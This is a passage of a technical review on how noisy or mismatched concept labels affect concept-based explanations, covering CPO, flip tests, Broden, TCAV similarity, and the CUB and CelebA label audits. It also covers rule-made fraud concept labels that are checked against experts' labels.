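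The formula also implies that CPO makes more cautious predictions. If 20% of the labels are wrong among examples that have the concept, cross-entropy settles at a predicted probability of 0.8. CPO settles where the opposing pushes from correct and wrong labels balance, at $0.8(1-p)^2 = 0.2p^2$, or $p = 2/3$. The yes-or-no answer is the same, but the CPO model is less sure of it. This agrees with Penaloza and colleagues' observation that CPO models tend to be more uncertain about most concepts, and this caution may be part of what helps when labels are unreliable.

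The experiments support the method more strongly than the proof does. Penaloza and colleagues trained joint CBMs on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a set of face photographs. With no added errors, CPO raised accuracy on the final task from 75.3% to 80.0% on CUB, from 90.0% to 91.5% on AwA2 and from 28.3% to 31.0% on CelebA. They then flipped 10% to 40% of the concept labels at random. CBMs trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy of the models tested, and interventions still worked well on them except at the highest flip rates.

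Penaloza and colleagues also made the errors more realistic in two ways. CUB's annotators had rated their own confidence from 1 to 4, so they flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of the next, and so on up to 40%. CPO reached 79.3% task accuracy, compared with 73.3% for cross-entropy. They also introduced errors within groups of related concepts, as when someone marks red wings as brown. With 40% of the groups affected, CPO reached 78.0% and cross-entropy 68.2%.

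CPO helped the concept predictions less. In that last test, its concept AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.652 for cross-entropy. AUC is the chance that the model ranks an example with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. CPO had scored 0.952 before the errors were added, so its concept predictions lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Its task accuracy fell by only two points, from 80.0% to 78.0%. As with Park and colleagues' joint models, stable task accuracy did not mean that the explanations were still reliable.

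### What uniform flips cannot show

Flip experiments let a researcher set the exact error rate and compare the result with the original labels. They also make errors independent from one image to the next, which errors from real sources seldom are. If 20% of crow photographs have a flipped label for wing colour, the other 80% are still correct, and a model can recover the right label by averaging over them all. But a rule or language model that gets wing colour wrong for crows in general repeats the mistake on every crow photograph, so averaging reproduces the error.

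The more structured tests only partly close this gap. Park and colleagues also tried errors that affected neighbouring concepts in the list or stayed within groups such as wing colour, and found roughly the same decline as with uniform flips. But they still selected the affected photographs at random. In Penaloza and colleagues' confidence test, the error rate did vary with the example, but the direction of the errors followed no consistent pattern that the model could learn instead. None of these tests includes anything like the trigger in the 88% example.

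In one small experiment with labels from a real weak source, Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of CUB's concepts apply to each species and trained a CBM on the answers. By their measure, 21.8% of these labels agreed with the human ones. Yet the model named the species correctly 68.5% of the time, 5.8 percentage points less than with the human labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

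The difference makes sense if the purpose is to name the species, because ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same labels. Such labels can identify a species even if they are false. If a source swapped "present" and "absent" for every concept in CUB, a CBM could learn to name the birds as well as before, but every concept in its explanations would be wrong. Random flips make the labels less reliable for identifying species, so the model's accuracy falls and the errors are easier to notice.

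## Experiments that change the dataset a concept is borrowed from

Flip experiments change the labels but keep the images. Borrowing a concept from another dataset can change both, because each dataset has its own images, vocabulary and annotators. A researcher can measure the effect by explaining one model twice with the same method, changing only the probe dataset.

### One scene classifier, two sets of explanations

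Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the concept dataset for a network trained on Places365, photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They took their concepts from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and their parts.

Their simplest method fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels, with a penalty that removes concepts of little use. The concepts with the largest weights become the explanation:

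| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network is the same in both columns. A few concepts survive the change, such as "bed" for bedrooms, but most don't.

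One cause is the *base rate* of a concept, the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their explanations on 60% of each dataset, which gives about 730 dog images from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. With only 60 dog images among almost 12,000, the "dog" label can hardly improve the regression's fit, so the penalty tends to remove it. With 730, even a weak link between dogs and the images that the network classifies as corn fields can put "dog" in the explanation.

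Base rates explain only part of the difference between the two datasets' explanations. Chairs are about equally common in both (16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images), yet "chair" is among the top concepts for a legislative chamber only with ADE20k. The datasets also differ in what their images show. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

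Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well each probe dataset represents what the network learned. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained only on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The original layer would reproduce them perfectly, so any shortfall comes from the images used for retraining. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, though Pascal's smaller size may explain some of the difference. The researchers recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

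Network Dissection, which names single units, also gave different names when the dataset changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to name 123 units with ADE20k and again with Pascal. They report in the main text that 60 units got very different names, but the full list in their appendix has 69. One unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

A unit might respond to both things, in which case both names would be partly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore checked whether each of the 69 units passed the usual threshold for both names on the same dataset, and only 7 did. But the check can miss such units when the datasets use different words for the same object. For 13 of the 69 units, Pascal's name was "bus" or "airplane", which are "autobus" and "plane" in ADE20k. All 13 scored zero for Pascal's word on ADE20k, probably because no ADE20k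 image is labeled with that word. Two of the 13 were named "car" using ADE20k and "bus" using Pascal, and may respond to road vehicles in general.

### What a low cosine similarity proves

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one CAV on ADE20k and another on Pascal for each of 32 concepts with a base rate of at least 1%. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity was only 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. (This is the mean of the 32 values in the appendix. The main text gives 0.078, which is their median.) "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, 0.267, and "rock" the lowest, −0.024.

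The vectors do have something in common. About 14 of the 32 pairs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.09. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions exceed 0.09 only about 2% of the time, so we would expect fewer than one such pair by chance.

One might object that two different directions can both be valid for the same concept. The effect of unrelated variation that Pahde and colleagues described makes this possible. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by one and leaves the second alone, and the unrelated variation in the two has a correlation of +0.9 in dataset A and −0.9 in dataset B. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −0.9) in A and (1, 0.9) in B. The cosine similarity is

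$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + (-0.9)\cdot 0.9}{1 + 0.9^2} = \frac{0.19}{1.81} \approx 0.10$$

In this example, every label is correct and the network responds to the concept the same way in both datasets. A similarity near 0.1 therefore doesn't prove that the labels are wrong or that the word means different things in the two datasets.

A direction that is valid for detecting a concept can still give the wrong measure of its influence. Suppose a class score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first activation and by 1 for each unit of the second. The concept's real effect on the score is +0.5. A step along A's weights changes the score by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, while a step along B's weights changes it by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. TCAV would therefore count the concept against the class with one dataset and in favour of it with the other. A pattern-based CAV, which takes the difference between the two mean activations,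 would point along (1, 0) in both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, so their figure may include some of this effect.

CAVs fitted on different datasets may also differ by chance, since a CAV varies with the random examples used to fit it, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed. A comparison between datasets therefore needs a baseline measurement of how much the CAV varies across repeated fits within each dataset.

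Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, provide such a baseline for chest x-rays. They used two collections, NIH and CheXpert, and an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they fitted many CAVs, each on 250 x-rays with the condition and 250 without:

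| Cosine similarity | Single CAVs | Averaged CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Within NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Within CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Between NIH and CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Much of the low similarity between single CAVs came from noise, since even CAVs from the same collection hardly agreed. Averaging removed most of the noise, but averaged CAVs from different collections still differed far more than those from the same collection. The remaining gap could come from differences in the patients, the equipment or the labels, which programs had extracted from radiologists' written reports.

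Maksudov and colleagues interpret a score of 0.10 as a sign that concept vectors carry over between datasets, because random vectors would score about zero, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret 0.087 as a sign that the vectors are very different, because identical ones would score 1. The x-ray study's baseline supports an interpretation between these two. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal has no such baseline. Noise was probably smaller there because each dataset had thousands of training images, but how much smaller is unknown.

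A high similarity between two CAVs does not prove that they represent the correct concept either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted CAVs for 148 Broden objects, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that did not contain the object but that the CAV's classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. Although the second classifier never saw the object in training, it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal classifier and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

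Some of that similarity is built in, because the first classifier chose the second one's training images. The 74% accuracy is harder to dismiss, and suggests that classification depends heavily on surroundings and other correlated features. If two datasets share those correlations, such as horses appearing in fields, their CAVs could agree closely without capturing the horse itself.

### Newer attempts to move concepts between datasets

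In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger swap, taking six emotions from seven sources: three sets of stories written by language models, two collections of real faces and two sets of generated pictures. In each of three VLMs, they computed a vector for each emotion by taking its average activation, subtracting the average over all six emotions, and removing the main directions in which neutral examples vary.

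To compare two sets of vectors, they ranked all 15 pairs of emotions by distance in each set and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 when only the model changed and 0.66 when only the source of examples changed. The choice of examples affected the relations between emotions more than the choice of model did.

Most of the disagreement came from one face collection, RAF-DB. Its median correlation with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the rest. Xing and colleagues ranked RAF-DB's test photographs by their similarity to its "disgust" vector. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of the top 50 were labeled "disgust", while 32% to 46% were labeled "happiness" and 34% to 48% "neutral". With the other face collection, AffectNet, 66% to 80% of the top photographs were labeled "disgust", and most of the others "anger".

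Rarity alone does not explain this, because anger is about as rare as disgust in the RAF-DB test set (5.3% and 5.2%), yet 64% to 72% of the top photographs for "anger" had the right label. The disgust vector does separate disgust from the other five emotions reasonably well. When Xing and colleagues subtracted the average over the six emotions and chose the best-matching one, they identified 48% to 60% of RAF-DB's disgusted faces correctly. But a researcher who illustrated the vector with its top-ranked photographs would mostly show happy and neutral faces. RAF-DB differs from the other sources in its people, pictures and annotators, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

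The same study gives direct evidence that vectors with a low cosine similarity can have similar effects. Within one model, the vector derived from stories for an emotion and the one derived from pictures had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either one to the model's activations while it processed a face moved its answer towards that emotion by a similar amount.

Some concepts transfer well. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fitted classifiers to the activations of six small VLMs on driving-simulator images, then tested them on real street photographs. The classifiers correctly identified whether a pedestrian was present in 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 photographs. They counted pedestrians correctly in 61.5% to 90.4% of 52 photographs, where guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%.

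The design of the simulated images probably helped. They came in matched sets that were identical except for the concept, so the background could not predict the label. ADE20k and Pascal lack this control. However, the driving test covers only two concepts, with pedestrians about five metres away, and it measures only whether the classifiers detect a concept in new images. As the two-activation example showed, a classifier can do that well and still give the wrong sign for the concept's influence.

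Other transfer tests measure classification accuracy without checking the concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) presents a concept layer trained on 100 ImageNet classes and applied without further training to CUB and to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of objects. The layer classifies images nearly as accurately as CLIP does, but this is little evidence of whether "curved beak" kept its meaning.

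### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the scene

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" makes sense only if the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether a network trained on ImageNet could recognise such concepts by fitting a linear classifier for each one to the network's features. They scored concepts and scenes by average precision, which is high when the true examples rank first, and adjusted the scores to what they would be if every concept and scene were equally rare. A random ranking would score about 0.3%.

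The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On CUB, the gap was wider, with 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. A further comparison covered the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes, identified with a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five concepts all scored lower: "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

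The comparison favours the scenes and species, because their scores came from networks trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features. In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, linear classifiers on an ordinary network got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for a full CBM, which is trained to predict the concepts. But TCAV also relies on a linear classifier, so a concept that such a classifier can't detect is a poor basis for a TCAV explanation.

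People had trouble with the concepts too. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and showed them photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they saw, and the interface added up the corresponding weights for four possible scenes. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of a concept list and guessed which scene the network had chosen.

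| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Labelled concepts that participants found | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest total was the network's prediction. The differences in that column mean little, because results varied widely between participants and the groups had only 25 to 50 people. Given the choice, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

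The study also shows how the labels affect people reading an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking exactly the labelled concepts would produce the network's answer. Whenever a participant's total gave a scene other than the network's answer, the participant had therefore ticked different concepts from those in the dataset. Some of these differences are probably due to haste, but others may arise because participants and annotators applied the words differently. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing how the dataset was labelled.

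### How Broden merged its sources

Bau and colleagues built Broden from five collections: ADE20k, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. They wanted every label to be an English word, so they merged labels that shared a synonym and dropped positions such as "left" and "top". A pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" becomes "cat" and "leg" in Broden. They also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". Merging labels this way assumes that a shared word has the same meaning in every collection.

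The merging also seems to have missed some matches, because "bus" and "autobus" appear as separate labels in Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. This split lowers the Network Dissection score of a unit that detects buses, because every image labeled "autobus" counts as having no bus.

A program added Broden's colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version of the original paper. These synthetic labels are by far the most plentiful, averaging 59,250 images per colour, compared with 491 per object and 38 per scene.

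A missing label can be misleading too. According to *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), annotators marked every object in every image, but they marked every part only in the 2,000 validation images, not in the 20,210 training images. Bau and colleagues skip images that have no labels of the relevant category, so an image without any part labels doesn't affect the score for "leg". But if an annotator marked a chair's back and not its legs, the legs count as absent.

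*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) introduced Broden+, a revision of Broden that further unifies the object and part labels. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), Broden+ merged very similar concepts and removed the colours and the rarest concepts. The number of concepts fell from 1,197 to 1,002. Two explanations that both use "Broden labels" may therefore have different vocabularies.

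### Majority votes in the bird data

CUB's original labels describe individual photographs, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each. Koh and colleagues considered these labels noisy because the crowdworkers who supplied them were not bird experts. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a species-wide vote on each attribute, then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

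Voting works well against random errors. If each worker is wrong one time in five, a majority of 30 will almost always be right, provided that all birds of the species look alike. The red-winged blackbird shows what happens when they don't. Males are black with red shoulder patches, and females are streaked brown. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Suppose that for this one, 20 show males with visible wings, 8 show females, and 2 show males whose wings are hidden behind reeds. Suppose also that workers mark "black wings" for 19 of the 20 visible males and for no other bird:

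| Photographs | Worker's label for "black wings" | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 19 males, wings visible | present | present |
| 1 male, wings visible | absent (wrong) | present (corrected) |
| 8 females | absent | present (wrong) |
| 2 males, wings hidden | absent | present (not visible) |

Nineteen of 30 is a majority, so all 30 photographs get the label "black wings". The vote corrects one mistake, but it also gives eight brown birds the wrong label and applies the label to two photographs that don't show the feature.

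Correcting a concept in a model trained on these labels can make its answer worse. In an independently trained CBM, the decision layer was trained on this species only with black wings. If a user correctly changes "black wings" to absent for a female, the score for the correct species will usually fall. Hidden wings cause a similar problem because Koh and colleagues marked hidden parts as absent in their simulated corrections but not in the training labels. A hidden wing on this species is therefore labeled black in training but "not black" in a correction.

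Majority voting can also remove a feature from the labels. If 13 of 30 workers choose "red belly" and 12 choose "rufous belly", neither has a majority, so the whole species is labelled as having neither colour.

### Face attributes in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "bald" and "oval face". Its creators say only that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, audited the labels in three ways.

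Two people first labeled 1,000 of the photographs independently. They agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on 512 photographs for "high cheekbones", 490 for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face", when random labeling would produce about 500 disagreements.

Wu and colleagues then found 5,068 pairs of photographs in CelebA that show the same face image twice, for example with different brightness. CelebA's labels should match within each pair, but they conflicted in 10 pairs for "eyeglasses" and in 860 for "pointy nose". For "high cheekbones", they conflicted in 343 pairs, or about 7%. CelebA's labels for this attribute are thus fairly repeatable, although two people working independently could not agree on what it means. A network could learn how the company applied the label, but a reader of the explanation would have no reliable way to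 tell which faces count as having high cheekbones.

For the 12 attributes on which people do agree, Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 photographs with each label. Errors were often concentrated on one side:

| Attribute | Wrong among "true" labels | Wrong among "false" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
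| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two rates for "mouth slightly open". If a researcher collects CelebA's "bald" photographs to fit a CAV, more than 40% of them will show people who aren't bald. Not all the errors are the company's fault, because the auditors looked at cropped faces and the company may have seen whole photographs in which the necklace was visible. But many concept models also receive cropped faces, so for them the label refers to something outside the picture.

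CelebA's labels can also contradict one another, as when the same face is labeled both "goatee" and "no beard". *LogicNet* (2023) notes that the creators of earlier face datasets did not check for such conflicts. It introduces a cleaned version of the related attributes, with an estimated consistency of 88.73%. Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels in CelebA, among other datasets, so their CelebA experiments started from labels that already had errors.

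Wu and colleagues also tested how these errors affect models. They corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open", partly by hand and partly with classifiers, and labelled the whole test set by hand. Four kinds of network trained on the original labels scored about 94% on the original test labels but only 85% to 86% on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored over 95%. For one type of network, they also mapped which parts of the face influenced the answer. The network relied mainly on the mouth when trained on the corrected labels, but its map showed no clear focus on the mouth when it was trained on the original ones.

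## Rule-made concept labels checked against experts

People labelled CUB and CelebA by looking at the photographs, but a rule assigns labels without anyone looking at the examples. Experts must therefore check separately how well the labels match the concept. Payment fraud has an unusually full record of these checks because companies already run fraud rules and employ analysts who judge individual payments.

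### From a triggered rule to a concept label

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a model for detecting fraud built at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai. The online retailer in the study already ran every payment through a set of rules and then used a model to give it a risk score. The system accepted payments with very low scores, rejected those with very high scores and sent the rest to analysts. JOEL was meant to give the analysts reasons along with the score.

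Balayan and colleagues worked with fraud analysts to list the patterns, or concepts, that analysts look for. They grouped narrow concepts, such as a malformed name or address, under broader ones, such as "suspicious billing shipping". They then linked each rule to the concepts it seemed to imply. A rule for orders containing risky product styles maps to "suspicious items". A rule for users who tried *n* different cards in the past week maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Fraud specialists supervised the 300 links. A program then used the links to label 9.3 million payments. A payment that triggered both example rules would get all three labels.

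Each link between a rule and a concept turns a fact into a judgement. A computer can count without error how many cards a customer tried, but whether that number is suspicious depends on the case. An honest shopper may try three cards after forgetting that two have expired. The specialists approved the link in general, but nobody checked whether it held for that shopper. The labels also depend on which rules exist, because a concept counts as absent when a payment triggers no rule linked to it, even if no rule could have detected it.

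JOEL learns to predict concepts and fraud together, much like a joint CBM. Balayan and colleagues trained 71 versions and kept the one that caught the most fraud while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate payments. They used concept accuracy only to break ties.

### Twelve fraud concepts, two sets of labels

Balayan and colleagues first tested the chosen model on rule labels, using payments made two months after those they had used to select it. Three of the company's fraud experts then reviewed 1,561 payments and ticked the patterns they noticed in each. The last 561 of these payments served as a second test. The other 1,000 provided feedback: Balayan and colleagues trained the model further on them and repeated the test. The table gives the AUC for each concept, where 0.5 is guessing:

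| Concept | Rule labels | Expert labels | Expert labels, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Suspicious IP (internet address) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
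| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| High speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The published mean score was 0.84 on the rule labels, 0.54 on the expert labels before feedback and 0.61 on the expert labels after it. The twelve individual expert-label scores average slightly lower, at 0.53 before feedback and 0.60 after. Scores on the rule labels poorly predicted scores on the expert labels. Nine concepts scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on the rule labels but between 0.29 and 0.74 on the expert labels.

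"Suspicious items" fell furthest, to an AUC of 0.29. The ranking was largely reversed, with the model scoring a payment the experts marked below one they did not in 71% of such pairs. This is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the experts marked only 5% of the 561 payments, guessing would give an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the fall may come from the choice of payments. Balayan and colleagues do not report how they chose the 1,561, but they imitated the analysts' usual work, which consists of borderline cases. Most payments are obviously harmless, which makes a high AUC easy to reach on the full stream. Suppose a detector can only tell obviously harmless payments from the others, and 70% of the payments without the concept are obviously harmless. It ranks those correctly and guesses about the remaining 30%, so its AUC is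 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. On borderline payments alone, the same detector with the same labels has an AUC of 0.5.

Selecting borderline cases can even reverse a detector's ranking. Among payments with the same overall risk, those with a suspicious basket tend to have fewer other signs of risk. A detector that had learned to rely on those other signs, because they usually accompany suspicious baskets, would then give the suspicious baskets lower scores. It is unclear from the published figures whether this happened to JOEL. But analysts read explanations mainly for borderline payments, so a detector that works only on clear-cut ones is of little use to them.

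The experts may also have been unreliable. In a small preliminary test, the three analysts had accuracies of 64%, 61% and 60%, and the minimum for taking part was 50%. These figures seem to describe how well they recognised fraud, not how well they applied the concepts. We can still work out what would follow if their concept labels were no better. Let $\alpha$ be the share of "present" labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of "absent" labels that are wrong. If the mistakes are random,

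$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

because a pair with one wrong label compares two payments of the same kind, which contributes one half on average, and a pair with two wrong labels counts in reverse. Suppose a concept occurs in a fifth of payments and the experts mislabel 40% of them at random. A detector with a true AUC of 0.85 would then score about 0.55, close to JOEL's mean.

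The results after feedback are evidence against this explanation. If experts mislabel 40% of payments at random, $\alpha+\beta$ is at least 0.8, and even a perfect detector cannot score above 0.6. Yet after feedback, six concepts scored above 0.7 on expert labels that were not used to train the model. The experts' labels for those six must have followed some pattern, though it may partly reflect the habits of three people. Random mistakes also pull the AUC only towards 0.5, so they cannot explain the score of 0.29 for "suspicious items". Reversing the model's original ranking for that concept would have given 0.71, the same score as after feedback.

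The rules also covered legitimate behaviour poorly, as Balayan and colleagues point out. They were built to catch anomalies, so many customers with a long, clean purchase history were probably labelled as not having one. All three reassuring concepts scored below 0.5 on the expert labels. Poor coverage doesn't explain the other failures, however. "Suspicious delivery" had only five rules, all rarely triggered, yet its score fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, while the score for "Suspicious customer" fell from 0.94 to 0.46.

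The two sets of labels may also record different things. A rule applies its label wherever its condition holds, while the analysts ticked what stood out to them as they decided about a payment. If a loyal customer's basket contains a risky product, the rule may apply "suspicious items" while an analyst sees no reason to tick it, and both would be right by their own standards. But the reader of the explanation is another analyst, who will probably understand the label as a colleague would.

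Feedback lowered the scores for four concepts, three of which had started below 0.5. For those three, training on the experts' labels made the model worse at predicting the same experts' later labels. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood the concepts differently, and suggest using only labels on which several analysts agree. The training setup may also have contributed, since the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.05 and had only 1,000 examples.

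### Combining rule labels with expert labels

In the follow-up study, Belém and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to predict 14 concepts along with fraud. For the baseline, they used only expert concept labels, which covered 842 payments. In the two-stage design, they trained a model on 4.8 million payments with rule labels, froze its hidden layers and then adjusted the output layers with expert labels, either alone or mixed with rule labels. In the hybrid design, they trained a model from scratch on batches in which 10% of the concept labels came from experts.

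The models were tested on expert-labelled payments, using two measures: the share of fraud caught when 5% of legitimate payments are wrongly flagged, and mean average precision for the concepts. The best baseline models caught only about 15% of the fraud, but six of them exceeded 50% on the concepts. After the first stage of the two-stage design, which used only rule labels, models typically caught over half the fraud but scored only 20% to 30% on the concepts. Training on 842 expert-labelled payments thus made models better at predicting which concepts an expert would tick than training on 4.8 million rule-labelled ones did.

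Belém and colleagues attribute the poor concept scores to errors in the rule labels. They describe the overlap between the rule labels and the expert labels as low but do not give the figure. They measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of marks that both sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the rules mark three concepts on a payment, an expert marks two, and one is the same, the index is 1/4. The scores may also have been poor because 37% of the expert-labelled payments were fraudulent, compared with 2% of the training data.

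The two-stage design that used only expert labels in the second stage gave the best compromise. It improved the concept score by 9.26% and fraud detection by 417.8% over the baseline. Both are relative gains, so from a starting point of 15%, the fraud detection gain would mean catching about 78% of the fraud.

The fraud gain cannot be credited to the concept labels, because the baseline learned from 842 payments and the other models from 4.8 million, all with correct fraud labels. Belém and colleagues call the gain unsurprising for this reason. Measuring what the concept labels added would require training an ordinary network on the same millions of payments without concepts. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on Feedzai data, also with 4.8 million training payments. Its ordinary network caught 65.6% of the fraud and a concept-based one caught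 60.6%, again with 5% of legitimate payments wrongly flagged.

Even the smaller gain is hard to interpret, because the hidden layers in the two-stage design had learned from both the fraud labels and the rule labels, and either could have helped the model predict concepts later. Testing a version whose first stage used only fraud labels would separate the two effects.

### Using experts to interpret the rules

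ConceptDistil instead uses the rules that each payment triggered as some of the inputs to classifiers called concept teachers. Bento and colleagues drew 2,643 payments at random from those that the existing fraud system was least certain about, had analysts label them, and trained the teachers on 1,934 of them. In a teacher, the rule about trying several cards could count for a concept, against it or not at all, depending on how the analysts had labelled similar payments.

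The teachers then estimated the probability of each concept for 460,000 other payments, and a neural network was trained on these estimates without the triggered rules as input. On 506 expert-labelled payments held back for testing, the teachers had a mean AUC of 0.757 and the network 0.781. Bento and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger training set, though a difference this small on 506 payments could be partly due to chance.

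ConceptDistil's six concepts were all in JOEL too. In JOEL, these six averaged 0.57 on the expert labels and 0.64 after feedback. The two papers' figures are only roughly comparable because the payments differed, and perhaps the analysts did too. Still, ConceptDistil was tested only on payments that were hard for the fraud system, and its results show that experts label such payments consistently enough for a model to predict their labels fairly well.

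The teachers' inputs include the decisions that analysts had made about the payments. If analysts who reject a payment also tend to tick "suspicious email", a teacher can predict the tick from the rejection without any evidence about the email address. The concept label then carries information about the final decision, which can cause leakage. Some link between concept and decision is legitimate, since experts ticked "suspicious email" on 30% of the fraudulent payments and 19% of the others. For "suspicious items", the figures were 22% and 17%, so that concept alone is a weak predictor of fraud.

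*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) used the same teachers and the same expert-labelled payments. It arranges the concepts in a causal graph that ends in the fraud model's score. In one example, the lack of a good customer history makes several suspicious concepts more likely, and "suspicious device" then contributes most to the score.

The concepts in these graphs matched the experts' labels about 82.5% of the time. Each of the six concepts occurs in only 11% to 24% of the expert-labelled payments, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 81.7% of the time. The difference is about 25 labels out of 3,036 (six for each of the 506 test payments). A network trained on the teachers' labels can still rank payments usefully, with an AUC of 0.78, so part of the problem is probably the cutoff. Moreira and colleagues count a concept as present if its probability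 exceeds one half, which seldom happens for a rare concept.

Some versions of DiConStruct nevertheless reproduced the fraud model's scores with a fidelity above 99%, meaning an average error of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These versions received the fraud model's score as an input, which accounts for much of their success. Fidelity measures only how closely the graph's score matches the fraud model's, so a high value does not show that the node called "suspicious device" detects suspicious devices.

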